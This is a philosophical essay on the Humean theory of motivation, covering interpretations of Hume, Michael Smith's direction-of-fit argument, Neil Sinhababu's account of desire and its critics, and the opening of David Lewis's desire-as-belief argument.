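Now suppose the friend says instead that a mango is delicious but tastes like nothing else. Plenty of people would still want to try one, although it has no familiar flavour that they could already have desired. Hume discusses a similar case, saying that a pleasure we know affects us more than a greater one whose nature we don't know, because we can think of the unknown one only under the general notion of pleasure. This implies that the unknown pleasure still affects us a little. To explain that, Hume, on Radcliffe's reading, apparently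 has to attribute to the man a desire for pleasure in general.

Modern Humeans readily do this. Pogge (2007), replying to a reader on the website AskPhilosophers, explains that for a Humean the belief that something will give you pleasure can motivate you only if you desire that pleasure. Hume might have agreed, since his list of calm passions includes a "general appetite to good", and he often treats good and pleasure as the same thing. If this appetite is a standing desire for pleasure, the man has only discovered a new way to satisfy it.

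But Hume does not mention the appetite when he explains how the prospect of pleasure produces a propensity, or in *Of the influence of belief*, where he attributes the effect of a believed idea to its liveliness and not to a desire that assists it.

Whether the man has a prior desire also depends on what counts as a desire. When he expects a pleasure, he tends to want it and try to get it. On the most widely held modern theory, which treats desires as tendencies to act, this means he already has a standing desire for pleasure. But for Hume a passion is an impression, an event in the mind. A tendency to have an impression is not itself an impression, just as being ticklish is not the same as laughing, so on his view the man's tendency is not a prior desire.

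So Hume could say that the belief produced the man's desire, and a modern Humean could say that the man had desired pleasure all along, and they might still agree about everything that happened in his mind. In Hume's own terms, the passages in the *Treatise* favour Cohon's reading, because they do not require a felt desire for pleasure before the belief, and Radcliffe has to add one to them.

### Causes that are not reasons

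Sandis doubts that Hume's view fits anywhere in the modern debate. Hume described belief as a kind of feeling, and on Sandis's interpretation only beliefs that come from reason alone are inert, while moral beliefs can move people by themselves. Sandis adds that a desire may be needed for action without being part of what motivates it, and compares this to Socrates' distinction in Plato's *Phaedo* between a cause and the conditions it needs in order to operate. For example, a person must be awake to laugh at a joke, but being awake is not what makes her laugh. If desires are sometimes only necessary conditions of this kind, Hume most closely resembles a moderate anti-Humean.

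The comparison with a background condition like being awake doesn't fit the man who wants a mango, because his belief causes the desire and the desire causes him to go and buy one. The desire's part in causing the action is enough for claim (1), even if the belief started the process.

Sandis also raises a more serious doubt, about the assumption on both sides of the modern debate that what motivates us is a reason for which we act. He argues that Hume believed only in feelings that influence us, not in such reasons, and that one of these feelings can be the sense that we have a reason.

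This brings Sandis close to Millgram's sceptical reading, on which no reasoning can rationally require a desire or an action. Hume could hold this without denying that beliefs *cause* desires. Millgram says that most of us are simply built to stop wanting a persimmon when we learn that it is unripe, and suggests that evolution would favour creatures built this way. On this reading, a man who heard that mangoes are delicious and felt no interest in them would be built differently from most of us, but not irrational.

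Bad news can make someone faint, but the faint is not a conclusion she draws from the news. If the belief about a mango's taste causes the desire for it in the same way, Hume can consistently say that reason is inert and that beliefs about pleasure produce desires.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies a problem with this solution. In Book 3, Hume argues that morals move us, that reason alone does not, and that morals therefore do not come from reason. If the claim about reason means only that no reasoning has an action as its logical conclusion, the claim about morals has to mean that moral judgements do have actions as their logical conclusions, which Hume surely did not think. The sceptical reading therefore makes his psychology consistent but leaves his most famous argument about morality using "move" in two different senses.

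*Hume and practical reason* attacks the sceptical reading more directly, as the product of Kantian assumptions about what practical reason must be. It argues instead that practical reason, for Hume, includes the way people together put traits of character and moral values into words and evaluate them. Hume certainly thought that people do this, but in the *Dissertation* he defined reason in the strict sense as the judgement of truth and falsehood, and said that reason in this sense could never be a motive by itself.

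### Which modern claims can use Hume's authority

In the blank-verse prologue to the essay collection *Hume on Motivation and Virtue*, Pigden asks whether reason is the slave of the passions in Hume's sense and answers, "Perhaps not – but perhaps in Michael Smith's". Pigden's point is that a doctrine can be worth arguing about even if Hume never held it.

Hume's authority supports the claim that action needs a desire, since Cohon and Radcliffe can both accept that he believed it. It gives much less support to the claim that beliefs cannot produce desires. Radcliffe describes modern Humeans as also committed to this second claim, which is true of Sinhababu but not of Smith. Its defenders need an argument that does not rest on the *Treatise*.

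Smith cannot simply appeal to Hume to support his claim that a belief about what one would want if one's desires were coherent can *rationally* lead to a new desire. On Cohon's reading, Hume allows that beliefs can cause desires, but on Millgram's, he denies that reason ever requires a desire. For the same reason, philosophers who think it irrational not to take the means to one's ends should not assume that Hume agreed with them.

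Even Cohon's reading gives rationalists little help, because the beliefs that produce desires in these passages are about pleasure and pain. If the niece on the sofa hears that someone has left an excellent cake at her aunt's, Hume can easily explain why she starts wanting to go. The rationalist has to show that her belief that she ought to go could produce the same desire even if she expected no pleasure or pain to result.

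## Michael Smith's argument that having a reason means having a goal

Modern Humeans need an argument that does not depend on Hume's *Treatise*. Smith offered one in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987) and developed it in his book *The Moral Problem* (1994). He starts from the idea that anyone who acts for a reason has a goal, and concludes that having a goal is having a desire.

In *On Humeans, Anti-Humeans, and Motivation*, Smith (2004) argues that someone has a motivating reason to φ if and only if there is some ψ such that she desires to ψ and believes that she would ψ if she were to φ. Her reason consists of that desire and that belief. For example, a niece has a motivating reason to catch the bus if she wants to keep her aunt company and believes that she would do so if she caught it. She might not act on this reason, since she may have a stronger one for staying on the sofa.

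The thesis comes from Davidson, but Proctor (2010), in *How moral knowledge motivates*, points out that Smith replaced Davidson's broader class of pro attitudes with desires. In *The Moral Problem*, Smith also requires that the desire and the belief be "appropriately related", presumably because a person can have both without connecting them.

### Desires without feelings

Smith denies that a desire has to be felt, so he doesn't need Hume's calm passions to explain why the niece found only a sense of duty when she searched her feelings.

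Some desires seem to involve a feeling, most obviously hunger, but Holton (2009) points out in *Belief/Desire Psychology & The Humean Theory of Motivation* that even hunger is a doubtful case. Someone who has missed lunch and is absorbed in a film may notice no hunger until the credits. She wanted food all along, whether the feeling went away or she just wasn't attending to it. It is hard to say which happened, and the same puzzle arises about soldiers who don't notice their wounds during a battle.

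People can also be wrong about what they want. A man walks home by a long route that passes his former girlfriend's flat. He says he goes that way for the trees. Then she moves to another town, and he starts taking the shorter route. The trees are still there, so he probably wanted to see her, though he would have sincerely denied it. This mistake would be hard to understand if a desire were a feeling like an itch.

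Smith therefore treats a desire as a set of dispositions to act in certain ways under certain conditions. If the niece wants to keep her aunt company, she will tend to catch the bus if she thinks it goes there, to walk if she thinks the drivers are on strike, and to telephone if she thinks her aunt is too ill for visitors. These tendencies belong together because she expects the same result from each. This explains how the man who took the long way home could be mistaken, because people often learn about their own dispositions by watching what they do.

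A disposition is not quite the same as a fact about what someone would do. The niece might be disposed to visit but never go, because her mother telephones whenever she is about to leave.

Critics object that a disposition to act is not enough for desire. Holton describes a man, invented by the philosopher Quinn, who switches on every radio he can find but gets no pleasure or satisfaction from it. Many people hesitate to say that he wants the radios on. Anscombe imagined someone who says he wants a pin, thanks you when you give him one, and then puts it down. These examples are odd, but they don't show that desire requires pleasure. Psychologists have found that people can want something without liking it, and the man with the radios may be another case of this.

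### The shopper and the detective

If desires are dispositions, Smith still has to say which dispositions make a state a desire and which make it a belief. He starts from direction of fit, an idea that goes back to a story in Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957).

A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If neither makes a mistake, the two lists end up the same. Suppose that both lists say "butter" but the man has bought margarine. The detective's mistake is in his record, and he can correct it by changing "butter" to "margarine", but the shopper's mistake is in what he bought, so it would be absurd for him to correct his list. He ought to go back to the shop.

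The lists have the same content, since they contain the same word, but they differ in what each man should do when his list does not match the shopping basket. Hume's scale of brightness had no place for desires, but Anscombe's story suggests that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as the aunt's having company, and differ in function.

Mark Platts applied the idea to states of mind in *Ways of Meaning* (1979). According to Platts, beliefs aim at truth, so a false belief has failed and its holder should discard it. Desires aim at realisation, but an unrealised desire has not failed, and we should, crudely speaking, change the world to fit it.

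Platts's formulation is partly metaphorical, since states of mind don't literally aim at anything. Smith replaces the metaphor with a claim about what beliefs and desires tend to do. Very roughly, a person's belief that p tends to disappear when she has a perception that not-p, while a desire that p tends to endure in that situation and disposes her to bring it about that p.

If the niece believes that her aunt has company and then sees through the window that she is alone, she stops believing it. She still wants her aunt to have company, so she rings the doorbell. Smith offers the definition as a simplification, and critics have since described beliefs that persist despite contrary evidence and desires that easily fade, which do not seem to fit it.

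### From a reason to a goal, and from a goal to a desire

With these pieces in place, the argument is short:

1. Anyone who has a motivating reason has a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit. Someone who finds that the world does not match her goal has grounds for changing the world, not for giving up the goal.
3. Beliefs must fit the world, so no belief can be the having of a goal.
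4. Desires are the only states that the world must fit.
5. Therefore, anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire.

Smith adds a belief because no one can work out what to do from a goal alone. The niece may want to keep her aunt company, but she has no reason to board the number 12 until she believes that it will take her to her aunt.

Suppose she walks to the stop and reads that the number 12 is not running. She looks up the trains. When she arrives, her aunt doesn't answer the front door, so she tries the back. At each setback she sees that she is not yet keeping her aunt company, but the state that got her off the sofa persists, and she tries something else. That state has the direction of fit of a desire, whether or not she longs to be there and whether she is going out of affection or duty.

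Anti-Humeans will say that what motivates a person to visit someone is her belief that she ought to. But this belief can be true while she sits on the sofa all evening, so noticing that she is still there gives her no reason to doubt it. It gives her a reason to get up only if she is disposed to treat her absence as something to put right, and Smith calls that disposition a desire. Defenders of besires reply that the belief and the disposition could be a single state, and Smith's definition may not rule this out.

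Smith's argument improves on Hume's by not assuming that reason only discovers truth and falsehood, the premise that rationalists had least reason to grant. They can think that reason determines what we should do and still agree that a person who acts accordingly has a goal.

The step most open to question is the claim that desires are the only states the world must fit. Hopes and wishes seem to be such states too. Holton says Smith responds by restating the theory in terms of pro attitudes, a term borrowed from Davidson. This covers hopes and wishes, but Holton thinks intentions are harder to include. We control our intentions in a way that we don't control our desires, and an intention can plausibly motivate. If Smith widens "desire" to cover whatever gets people to act, he can be accused of making his theory trivial.

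Proctor attacks an earlier step in the argument, the claim that a motivating reason involves a goal. He denies that people always act to bring about some end state. Someone who hums while washing up may not be trying to achieve anything by it. Smith can reply that the goal may simply be to hum, since his thesis doesn't require the goal to be a further result of the action. That seems right, though it uses "goal" in a much weaker sense than the word suggests.

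### Explanation by purpose

According to Proctor, Smith meant to stay neutral about Davidson's claim that reasons cause actions. His argument is about what it is to explain an action by its purpose. If we say that the niece went in order to keep her aunt company, we attribute a goal to her, and Smith claims that her having this goal consists in her having a desire. The desire therefore does not cause her to have the goal, just as the trees that make up a forest do not cause the forest.

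Many things help cause an action without being anyone's reason for it. In an example of Holton's, you keep standing on somebody's foot because you want to hurt him and believe that this will. You may think it is the best way to hurt him only because you are drunk. Your drunkenness helps explain what you did, but it does not give the action its purpose. Similarly, a neurologist could trace the movements of the niece's legs back to her brain without mentioning her aunt, and this account would be compatible with the explanation that she went to keep her aunt company.

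In a 2003 paper that Proctor quotes, Smith says that an event that can't be explained by a desire and a belief is "something that merely happened" rather than an action. If the niece sneezes on the bus, the sneeze has causes but no purpose, so it is not something she did for a reason. Smith's view makes the Humean theory a claim about what actions are. An experiment could show that people act less often than they think, but it is hard to see how one could find an action that no desire explains.

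It also means that Smith, unlike Hume, does not have to prove that reasoning never causes action. He can allow that the niece's reasoning started the chain of events that led to the bus, as long as that chain included a desire.

### Whether beliefs can produce desires

This concession underlies Pettit's complaint that Smith had missed the central issue of whether beliefs can rationally produce desires. Pettit added in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* that Smith's arguments would not settle that issue in the Humeans' favour. If the niece's belief about her aunt's illness can rationally lead her to want to visit, the rationalist has most of what he wanted, and it hardly matters that a desire precedes her action.

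To show that this is separate from the question of what motivating reasons are, Smith's *Reason and Desire* (1988) compares desires with beliefs. A tourist believes that it is Monday and that the museum closes on Mondays, so she concludes that the museum is closed. Her first two beliefs rationally explain the third, but we wouldn't call them her *motives* for believing it. When we say that a belief is motivated, we usually mean that it is wishful thinking, as when a father believes that his son is innocent because he can't bear the alternative.

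Smith thinks the same would be true if beliefs could rationally lead to desires. The niece's beliefs would explain why she wants to visit, but they would not motivate her desire, because they would not give her a goal to achieve by forming it. Christine Korsgaard and Thomas Nagel, both rationalists, had written as though rationalists must defend the claim that beliefs can be motives. Smith says they misdescribe their own position and should say instead that beliefs can rationally produce motives, which is compatible with the Humean theory of motivation.

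He insists that this is not just a point about words. But a rationalist could take his advice and give up very little. If reasoning alone can make the niece want to visit, few rationalists will mind calling the want, rather than the reasoning, her motive.

Smith gives Pettit a better answer in the same paper, where he argues that rationalists can disagree about whether beliefs alone produce desires. Nagel describes a man who wants to move his heel when he realises that it is on someone's gouty toe. Smith's "belief-rationalist" thinks that in a rational person the beliefs about the toe produce this desire by themselves. A "desire-rationalist" thinks that they produce it only with the help of a background desire that everybody's desires be satisfied. The desire-rationalist still counts as a rationalist because he also claims that every fully rational being has that background desire.

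Both views can explain why someone might leave his heel where it is. On one view, rage or grief may stop his beliefs from having their proper effect; on the other, it may deprive him of the background desire. Ordinary explanations don't show which view is right either, since "I was hurting him" could be the complete explanation or could leave an obvious desire unstated. So the question Pettit thought central does not divide the two sides cleanly. A desire-rationalist agrees with the strictest Humeans that beliefs never produce desires unaided, but still holds that reason requires everyone to care about other people.

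Smith's theory also allows rational requirements on desire that Hume would have rejected. Hume traced every criticism of a desire to a false belief. This explains what is wrong with a man's desire to drink what is in his glass when he thinks it is gin and tonic but it is gin and petrol. But suppose a man wants to buy a Picasso, believes that the painting in front of him is one, and has no desire to buy it. Smith considers him grossly irrational, even though his beliefs may be faultless. The requirement this man violates needs careful wording, because Smith remarks that he himself wants money and believes he could get some by killing his wife and collecting the insurance, yet is surely not irrational for having no desire to kill her.

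Smith makes a similar claim about value judgements in his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium with Lewis and Johnston. He holds that someone who judges an action desirable either has a motivating reason to do it or is irrational. Michael Stocker had pointed out that tiredness, illness and despair can leave people unmoved by things they still think good. An exhausted niece, for example, could be sure that she ought to visit and still not want to go. Smith takes such cases to show that the judgement and the desire are separate states, and that something has gone wrong when the desire is missing.

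### What Smith kept and what he withdrew

In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) revisits *The Moral Problem* after thirty years. He still thinks that Hume was right about motivation, and that motivating reasons are intrinsic desires paired with beliefs about means. He now says these pairs explain actions causally as well as by purpose. This brings him closer to Davidson, although the argument from goals does not require the causal claim.

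Smith also replies to Dancy's view that motivating reasons are considerations. He accepts that the aunt's illness is a motivating reason in one sense, because the niece attends to it when she deliberates. Her desire and belief stay in the background, but the illness moves her only because she has them. He adds that many creatures act without deliberating. Kangaroos, magpies and great white sharks have goals and ways of pursuing them, though presumably none of them weighs considerations.

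The animal examples are good evidence that action does not require deliberation, but weaker evidence against the anti-Humean, who can agree that desires move sharks and still say that people are sometimes moved in another way.

Smith withdraws an argument about which desires people ought to have. In *The Moral Problem* he had said that something is desirable if we would want it once our desires were immune to reasoned criticism. To keep morality objective, he needed every possible being with such desires to want the same things. He expected that as moral reasoning improved, people would come to agree about what is desirable, and that their desires would follow.

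Smith now thinks this argument fails. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who each work their moral beliefs and desires into a coherent whole. Shinger ends up a utilitarian and Shcanlon a contractualist, and each is satisfied with his grounds for rejecting the other's premises. To say which of them is the ideal reasoner, we would have to know whose premises are credible, which requires knowing what is desirable. But the agreement of ideal reasoners was supposed to establish what is desirable. In the book, Smith had tried to disqualify reasoners guilty of groupthink or arrogance, but he now admits he could not identify them without assuming the answer.

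He also no longer requires rational people to agree about things outside morality. If one person wants to spend her life gardening and another wants to spend hers playing chess, neither has made a mistake.

Smith's new argument starts from the idea that agents can be better or worse by a standard that comes with the kind of thing they are, just as a good parasite is one that succeeds in living off its host. Ideal agents would reliably do what they have most reason to do, even if circumstances changed. But an agent's later desires may conflict with her earlier ones, and other people may get in her way. Smith argues that ideal agents would be most reliable if they all wanted everyone to have the abilities that agents need, and wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of them. He concludes that everyone has reason to help others and not to interfere with them, whatever else they want.

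Smith's argument is ingenious, but he needs to explain why falling short of the standard for agents gives someone a reason to act differently. A clumsy burglar falls short of the standard for burglars, and this gives him no reason to practise. Perhaps the difference is that a burglar can give up burglary, while nobody can stop being an agent and still ask what to do. Even if this explanation works, Smith has compared his ideal only with a Humean rival, and he leaves showing that it is the best one for later.

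Smith calls his new view of normative reasons "anti-Humean", but it does not change his theory of motivation. The niece's sister, who stayed at home watching television, has a reason to help her aunt even if she has no desire to, but she will not act on that reason until she wants to help.

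## Neil Sinhababu's argument from how desires feel and behave

Smith's theory is a claim about what actions are, whereas Neil Sinhababu defends a stronger theory as a hypothesis about human psychology. In *The Humean Theory of Motivation Reformulated and Defended*, Sinhababu (2009) claims only that human motivation is Humean, and he thinks other possible agents might be different. In *Reply to Symposiasts* (2018), he remarks that if there are angels, perhaps they can reason from beliefs to new desires, but that humans can't.

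The theory has two parts:

1. The Desire-Belief Theory of Action: action requires a desire, and it requires no other mental state except a belief about how to satisfy that desire.
2. "Desire Out? Desire In!": reasoning can end in a change of desire only if a desire was among its premises.

The first part rules out beliefs that move people on their own, and also anything else that action might require, such as a separate act of will. It leaves open whether action always needs a belief. Sinhababu points out that someone who just wants to move his hand may not need the trivial belief that moving his hand would satisfy that desire. The second part is only about reasoning, so it allows desires to change in other ways, as when a good dinner ends a desire to eat.

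Sinhababu reworded both parts in his book *Humean Nature* (2017), which he summarises in *Précis of Humean Nature* (2018). A person is motivated to do something if and only if she desires some end and believes that doing it would make that end more likely. Reasoning creates a desire for a means by combining a desire for an end with such a belief, and removes the desire for the means by separating the two. The niece stops wanting to catch the number 12 when she learns that it isn't running, but this reasoning cannot change her wish to see her aunt.

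### What desires do besides cause action

Sinhababu identifies desires by their tendency to cause action and by their other effects, so that his theory is not trivially true. Nomy Arpaly (2018), in a review of *Humean Nature*, traces the central idea to Timothy Schroeder's book *Three Faces of Desire*.

According to Sinhababu, every desire affects pleasure and attention, and vivid sights, smells or mental images of its object strengthen these effects. A hungry man is pleased to hear that dinner is nearly ready and displeased to hear that it has burnt. In a kitchen, he notices the coconut cream pie and not the hum of the refrigerator. If he can smell the pie, he wants it more, enjoys the thought of it more and finds it harder to ignore.

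He also divides desires into two "flavors", positive desire and aversion. Someone with a positive desire for a delicious meal feels delight when she expects to get it and disappointment when she doesn't. Someone with an aversion to missing a flight feels anxiety when she expects to miss it and relief when she doesn't.

Sinhababu takes the point about vividness from Hume's story about the Athenians. Themistocles had a secret plan to burn the ships of the other Greeks, and the Athenians had him explain it to Aristides alone. Aristides reported that it would be very advantageous but very unjust, and they voted it down unanimously. Hume thought that "advantage" was too general to picture, so the vote didn't show a great love of justice. If the Athenians had been able to imagine the burning ships, he thought, they might have voted the other way.

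In his reply to critics, Sinhababu calculates the force of a motive by multiplying the strength of the desire by how likely the person thinks it is that acting will satisfy it. A vivid image temporarily adds to the desire's strength. Suppose a writer's desire to work has a strength of 10 and his desire to watch television a strength of 6, and he is sure that he can satisfy either. He will work. But if the television is on in front of him and adds 5 to his desire to watch, he will watch it instead. Only the original 10 and 6 determine what it is rational for him to do. The numbers are invented, and Sinhababu expects it to be a long time before anyone can measure the real ones.

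Arpaly, who broadly agrees with Sinhababu, thinks he ties pleasure too closely to motivation. Some people greatly enjoy daydreaming about things they would never do, even for a large bribe and with no risk of getting caught. Sinhababu could reply that a strong aversion holds them back, but by his own account that aversion should spoil the daydream. Pleasure at the thought of something is therefore evidence of a desire, but not a good measure of how strongly that desire will motivate someone.

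### Acting out of duty

People who act from duty often say they are doing what they have to do, not what they want to do. In 1894 J. G. Schurman called the feeling of obligation simple and unanalysable, and John Searle has since objected that Humeans blur the difference between wanting to do something and having to. Sinhababu accepts that the feelings differ. He says that a Humean who merely adds a desire to do one's duty would explain the behaviour but not what deciding feels like.

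Sinhababu imagines a teacher who has promised to return his students' papers in the morning. Friends stop by on their way to a party. In one version, the teacher is tempted. The party seems exciting and missing it would disappoint him, but the thought of facing his students empty-handed fills him with dread. Sinhababu explains these feelings by attributing to the teacher a positive desire to go to the party and an aversion to breaking his promise.

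A rationalist could say that the dread comes from the teacher's belief that he ought to keep his promise. Sinhababu replies that a man who gets up and moves because he is surrounded by bees also feels anxiety rather than disappointment, and no moral belief explains his anxiety. Both sides need aversions to explain the man with the bees, and aversions can also explain the teacher without a second source of motivation.

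In the other version the teacher never seriously considers the party. He feels drawn to it, but grading seems necessary, and he acts on the calmer motive. Sinhababu says this motive is calm because wrongdoing in general is hard to picture, and because a reliable person is confident that he won't fail and so doesn't imagine failing. Similarly, if someone offered Sinhababu's family $100 for him to jump from a fourth-floor window, he would refuse without picturing the fall. But if a billionaire offered $100 million to Doctors Without Borders on the same terms, he would have to consider it, and his fear of dying would become violent.

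Sinhababu improves on Hume's account of calm passions by adding a way to tell a calm desire from a product of reason. A calm desire should become violent when something makes its object vivid. For example, a husband's aversion to infidelity may be calm while he is travelling but much less so when he hears his wife's voice on the phone.

### What to look for in the niece

If an aversion to leaving her aunt alone gets the niece off the sofa, we should find other signs of it. She will feel anxious when she reads that the bus isn't running, and relieved when she finds a train. While she is on the sofa, her attention will keep returning to the telephone. If her aunt rings and sounds frail, she will feel a stronger pull to go, even if she learns nothing new.

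The signs can also show *which* desire she has. Suppose she hears that a neighbour is already sitting with her aunt. If all she wanted was for her aunt to have company, she should be pleased. If she is still uneasy, she may have an aversion to neglecting her family, which the neighbour's visit doesn't satisfy.

Suppose that she goes but shows none of these signs. The cancelled bus doesn't bother her, her aunt's voice makes no difference, and she doesn't think about the visit until it is time to leave. This should count heavily against Sinhababu's theory. But he says in the *Précis* that behaviour with no such emotional investment, as in some compulsions, isn't intentional action. If he said the same about the niece, who knows exactly why she is going, he would be protecting his theory by definition, and cases like hers could no longer count against it.

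The signs are better evidence for the first part of his theory than for the second. A rationalist who thinks the niece's reasoning produced a desire (which Nagel would call a motivated desire) also expects her to be anxious about the bus. To test the second part, we need to know whether she had a relevant desire before she reasoned.

### Roberta and the textile workers

Stephen Darwall's *Impartial Reason* (1983) uses the case of Roberta to argue that motivation need not come from an earlier desire. Roberta grows up comfortably in a small town and is only vaguely aware of poverty. At university she sees a film about textile workers in the American South, who suffer from brown lung and low wages and whose employers use violence to keep unions out. She is shocked and dismayed, and decides to spend a few hours a week handing out leaflets for a boycott. Darwall says that her awareness of the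 workers' suffering motivated her.

Sinhababu suggests that Roberta already wanted people not to suffer, and he treats her dismay as evidence of this desire. People feel bad when they discover that the world is further from what they want than they had thought, and Roberta has just discovered that there is much more suffering than she had supposed. Darwall considers a different suggestion, that she already wanted to relieve suffering and saw an opportunity to do so, which does sound wrong. Someone who wants people not to suffer would be sorry to learn about the workers, and happy if somebody else helped them first.

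Darwall also asks why she had never looked into other people's suffering if she cared about it. Sinhababu answers that he strongly desires that his mother not come to harm but rarely thinks about it, because she is healthy and lives somewhere safe. He adds that a sadist could watch the same film, picture the workers' lives just as clearly, and apply for a summer job as an anti-union thug.

Arpaly finds this reply convincing and offers a parallel. A carefree woman reads about compound interest and the dangers of not saving for retirement, becomes anxious and starts to save. It would be odd to conclude that she had not wanted to be financially secure before she read this.

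The parallel makes it plausible that Roberta had a relevant desire before she saw the film, but her dismay shows only that she had one by the time she felt dismayed. If the film gave her a new desire in its first ten minutes, that desire would make the rest of it just as upsetting. Sinhababu answers that ordinary desires already explain feelings like hers, so there is no need for a second process that creates desires out of beliefs. His case against Darwall depends on this appeal to simplicity.

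### Weakness of will, setting reasons aside and intention

Weakness of will is a problem for anyone who thinks that judgements about what to do control action. In Sinhababu's example, he is watching a rerun of *Buffy* at two in the morning, although he knows he should go to bed because he wants to attend a workshop on formal epistemology the next day. He stays up for another hour. On his account, because the programme is in front of him, its vivid images strengthen his initially weaker desire to keep watching until it outweighs his desire to attend the workshop.

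In 2009 Sinhababu added that the calm desire still controls his judgement, because vivid images increase a desire's effect on action more than its effect on attention. This is doubtful, since he is plainly paying attention to the television. His later explanation in the *Précis* is better. There, his judgement that he ought to stop wasting time online is simply a belief, and a belief can't move him by itself.

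Sinhababu doesn't define vividness, which is the larger difficulty. When the philosopher Kengo Miyazono pressed him on this, Sinhababu suggested that sensations are usually more vivid than imaginings, that attention makes things more vivid, and that particular things are easier to picture than general ones. These suggestions are reasonable, and psychologists could test them. Without an independent measure of vividness, it would be too easy to decide which object was more vivid by seeing which desire the person acted on.

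T. M. Scanlon objects that people don't always weigh their desires against one another. The head of a philosophy department, for example, may set his own interests aside without weighing them when deciding for the department. Sinhababu replies that the head has a strong aversion to letting those interests decide, and knows the aversion will prevail. He therefore sees hiring an underqualified friend as unavailable to him, and people don't weigh options they know are unavailable. This explanation fits an experienced head who knows himself well better than it fits someone in the first week of the job, who may exclude his friend's interests before he has any idea whether he can resist them.

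Sinhababu also reduces intentions to desires and beliefs. Roughly, someone intends an outcome if she desires it, believes a situation will arise in which she could make it more likely by acting in a certain way, and would act that way at once if she believed the situation had arisen. On his account, desire's effect on attention explains why people who intend to go to the library start thinking about how to get there.

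Arpaly has a good counterexample to Sinhababu's account of intention. Claudine wants to sleep with her former partner Gunnar, who will be coming to Paris on business. She knows that if he were there today she would ask him out. But she also dreads getting involved with him again, hopes to find him easier to resist by then, and is thinking of going to Australia during his visit. She meets Sinhababu's conditions for intending to sleep with Gunnar, yet she doesn't intend to.

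How much this matters depends on what a Humean has to defend. Baker (2014), in *The Abductive Case for Humeanism over Quasi-Perceptual Theories of Desire*, distinguishes a narrow Humeanism, which explains action by beliefs and desires only, from a broad one, which requires only that states that motivate be distinct from states that represent the world. If intentions are motivating states separate from desires, the narrow view, which Sinhababu holds, is false, but the broad view could still be true.

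### The argument from simplicity

Sinhababu's replies to these cases support one general argument:

1. Everyone needs desires to explain what people do when they are hungry, thirsty or surrounded by bees.
2. Desires, together with beliefs about means, can also explain the cases that rationalists cite.
3. To explain those cases, rationalists add a second source of motivation.
4. If two theories explain the same facts, we should prefer the one that needs fewer kinds of mental state and process.
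5. Therefore, we should prefer the Humean theory.

Olof Leffler (2022), in *How Simple is the Humean Theory of Motivation?*, objects that the theory has simpler rivals. Some philosophers hold that beliefs alone cause actions, and others that besires do. Both views explain action with one kind of state, while the Humean theory needs two. A besire may be complicated, but so is a desire that moves people, pleases them, directs their attention and comes in two kinds.

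Sinhababu had anticipated part of this in *Humean Nature*, where he says we want the simplest theory of the whole mind, not of any one phenomenon. Leffler answers that nobody has a theory of the whole mind, and that action, thought and feeling are an arbitrary selection of mental phenomena. This answer is weak, because we can tell that one theory adds something to another without having a complete version of either, and the selection isn't arbitrary if a single state affects all three, as hunger does.

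But Leffler is right that the argument does not work against every rival. It assumes that hunger and thirst are desires, not beliefs. Darwall's kind of rationalist accepts this assumption and so has to add something. Someone who thinks that even hunger moves people as a kind of belief rejects it, so Sinhababu needs a different argument against her. He could appeal to his remark that reasoning can neither create nor eliminate hunger.

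Leffler also argues that a Humean theory is no longer simple once it is made plausible. Suppose the niece wants to wake her aunt and believes that dropping a vase would do it, and the thought makes her so nervous that the vase slips from her hands. A desire and a matching belief caused this, but she didn't drop the vase for a reason. In a 2009 paper, Smith handles such cases by adding a third ingredient, a capacity to be instrumentally rational. However, beliefs and besires can make people nervous too, so the rival theories will probably need a third ingredient too.

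Leffler's last objection is that simplicity is only one theoretical virtue. A besire theory might fit better with our other beliefs about morality, in which case it isn't obvious which theory we should prefer. He cites Joshua May's observation that psychology has tended to become more complicated as it has improved. Sinhababu can accept this, since he says only that a theory should be no more complex than the data require.

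May has argued with Sinhababu more directly than any other rationalist. May (2013), in *Because I Believe It's the Right Thing to Do*, argues that the Humean theory rules out some of our ordinary explanations of action, and that Humeans therefore bear the burden of proof. Sinhababu (2019), in *Humean replies to Regard for Reason*, a response to May's 2018 book, says that his theory is compatible with the commonsense explanations May cites.

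May and Sinhababu also disagree about how to count mental processes. Sinhababu distinguishes them by what they connect, so he counts reasoning from beliefs alone to a desire as a different process from reasoning from a desire and a belief to a new desire. Rationalists must then posit an extra process. May rejects this way of counting and thinks rationalism is just as economical. If both kinds of reasoning count as one process, the Humean theory loses its advantage. Sinhababu's way of counting seems fairer, because the two sides are arguing about whether the first process exists.

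Another argument from economy applies *Morgan's Canon*, a rule from the study of animal minds. *Humean Moral Motivation* states the rule as saying that we should attribute a psychological mechanism to a creature only if nothing else could cause its behaviour. Desires and beliefs could produce moral action, so we should not credit humans with a special mechanism for it. The rule is a sensible default, but applied strictly it would prevent us from ever concluding that a creature has two ways of doing the same thing. People sometimes do have two ways, as when they can either recall the answer to a sum or work it out.

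May doubts that experiments will settle the matter. In *Joshua May's Reply* (2018), a letter published on a blog, he agrees that empirical research is "unfortunately not very useful" here, and says he aims to show that it gives us no reason to be Humeans. The case of Roberta shows why a decisive result is hard to get. Researchers could find people who show no sign of caring about some group, give them an argument, and see whether they come to care. If they did, a Humean could say that the argument had activated a dormant desire. To make his bet testable, Sinhababu would have to say in advance how someone with a dormant desire differs from someone with none.

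## David Lewis's argument that desires are not beliefs about the good

Sinhababu's argument from simplicity does not work against someone who thinks that desires are a kind of belief. David Lewis tried to refute one view of that sort with mathematics. In *Desire as belief* (1999, first published in 1988), Lewis imagines a philosophy department choosing between two candidates for a job. Neiss is your old friend, affable and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite but slightly better at philosophy. You reluctantly vote for Meane because you believe that it would be good, all things considered, for Meane to get the job. An anti-Humean says that this belief has moved you to act against your desires.

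Lewis replies that some desires are warm and others cold. Your desire to have Neiss as a colleague is warm, because you enjoy the prospect. Your desire to hire the best candidate is cold, but it can still move you, much as Hume's calm passions can. The anti-Humean can accept that you have this cold desire and identify it with your belief that hiring Meane would be good.

Beliefs and desires both come in degrees, so if desires are beliefs about the good, their degrees should match. If you are 70 per cent sure that it would be good for Meane to get the job, you should want it to degree 0.7. Lewis called this the desire-as-belief thesis. His argument applies whether the belief and the desire are a single state, sometimes called a besire, or two states that necessarily go together.

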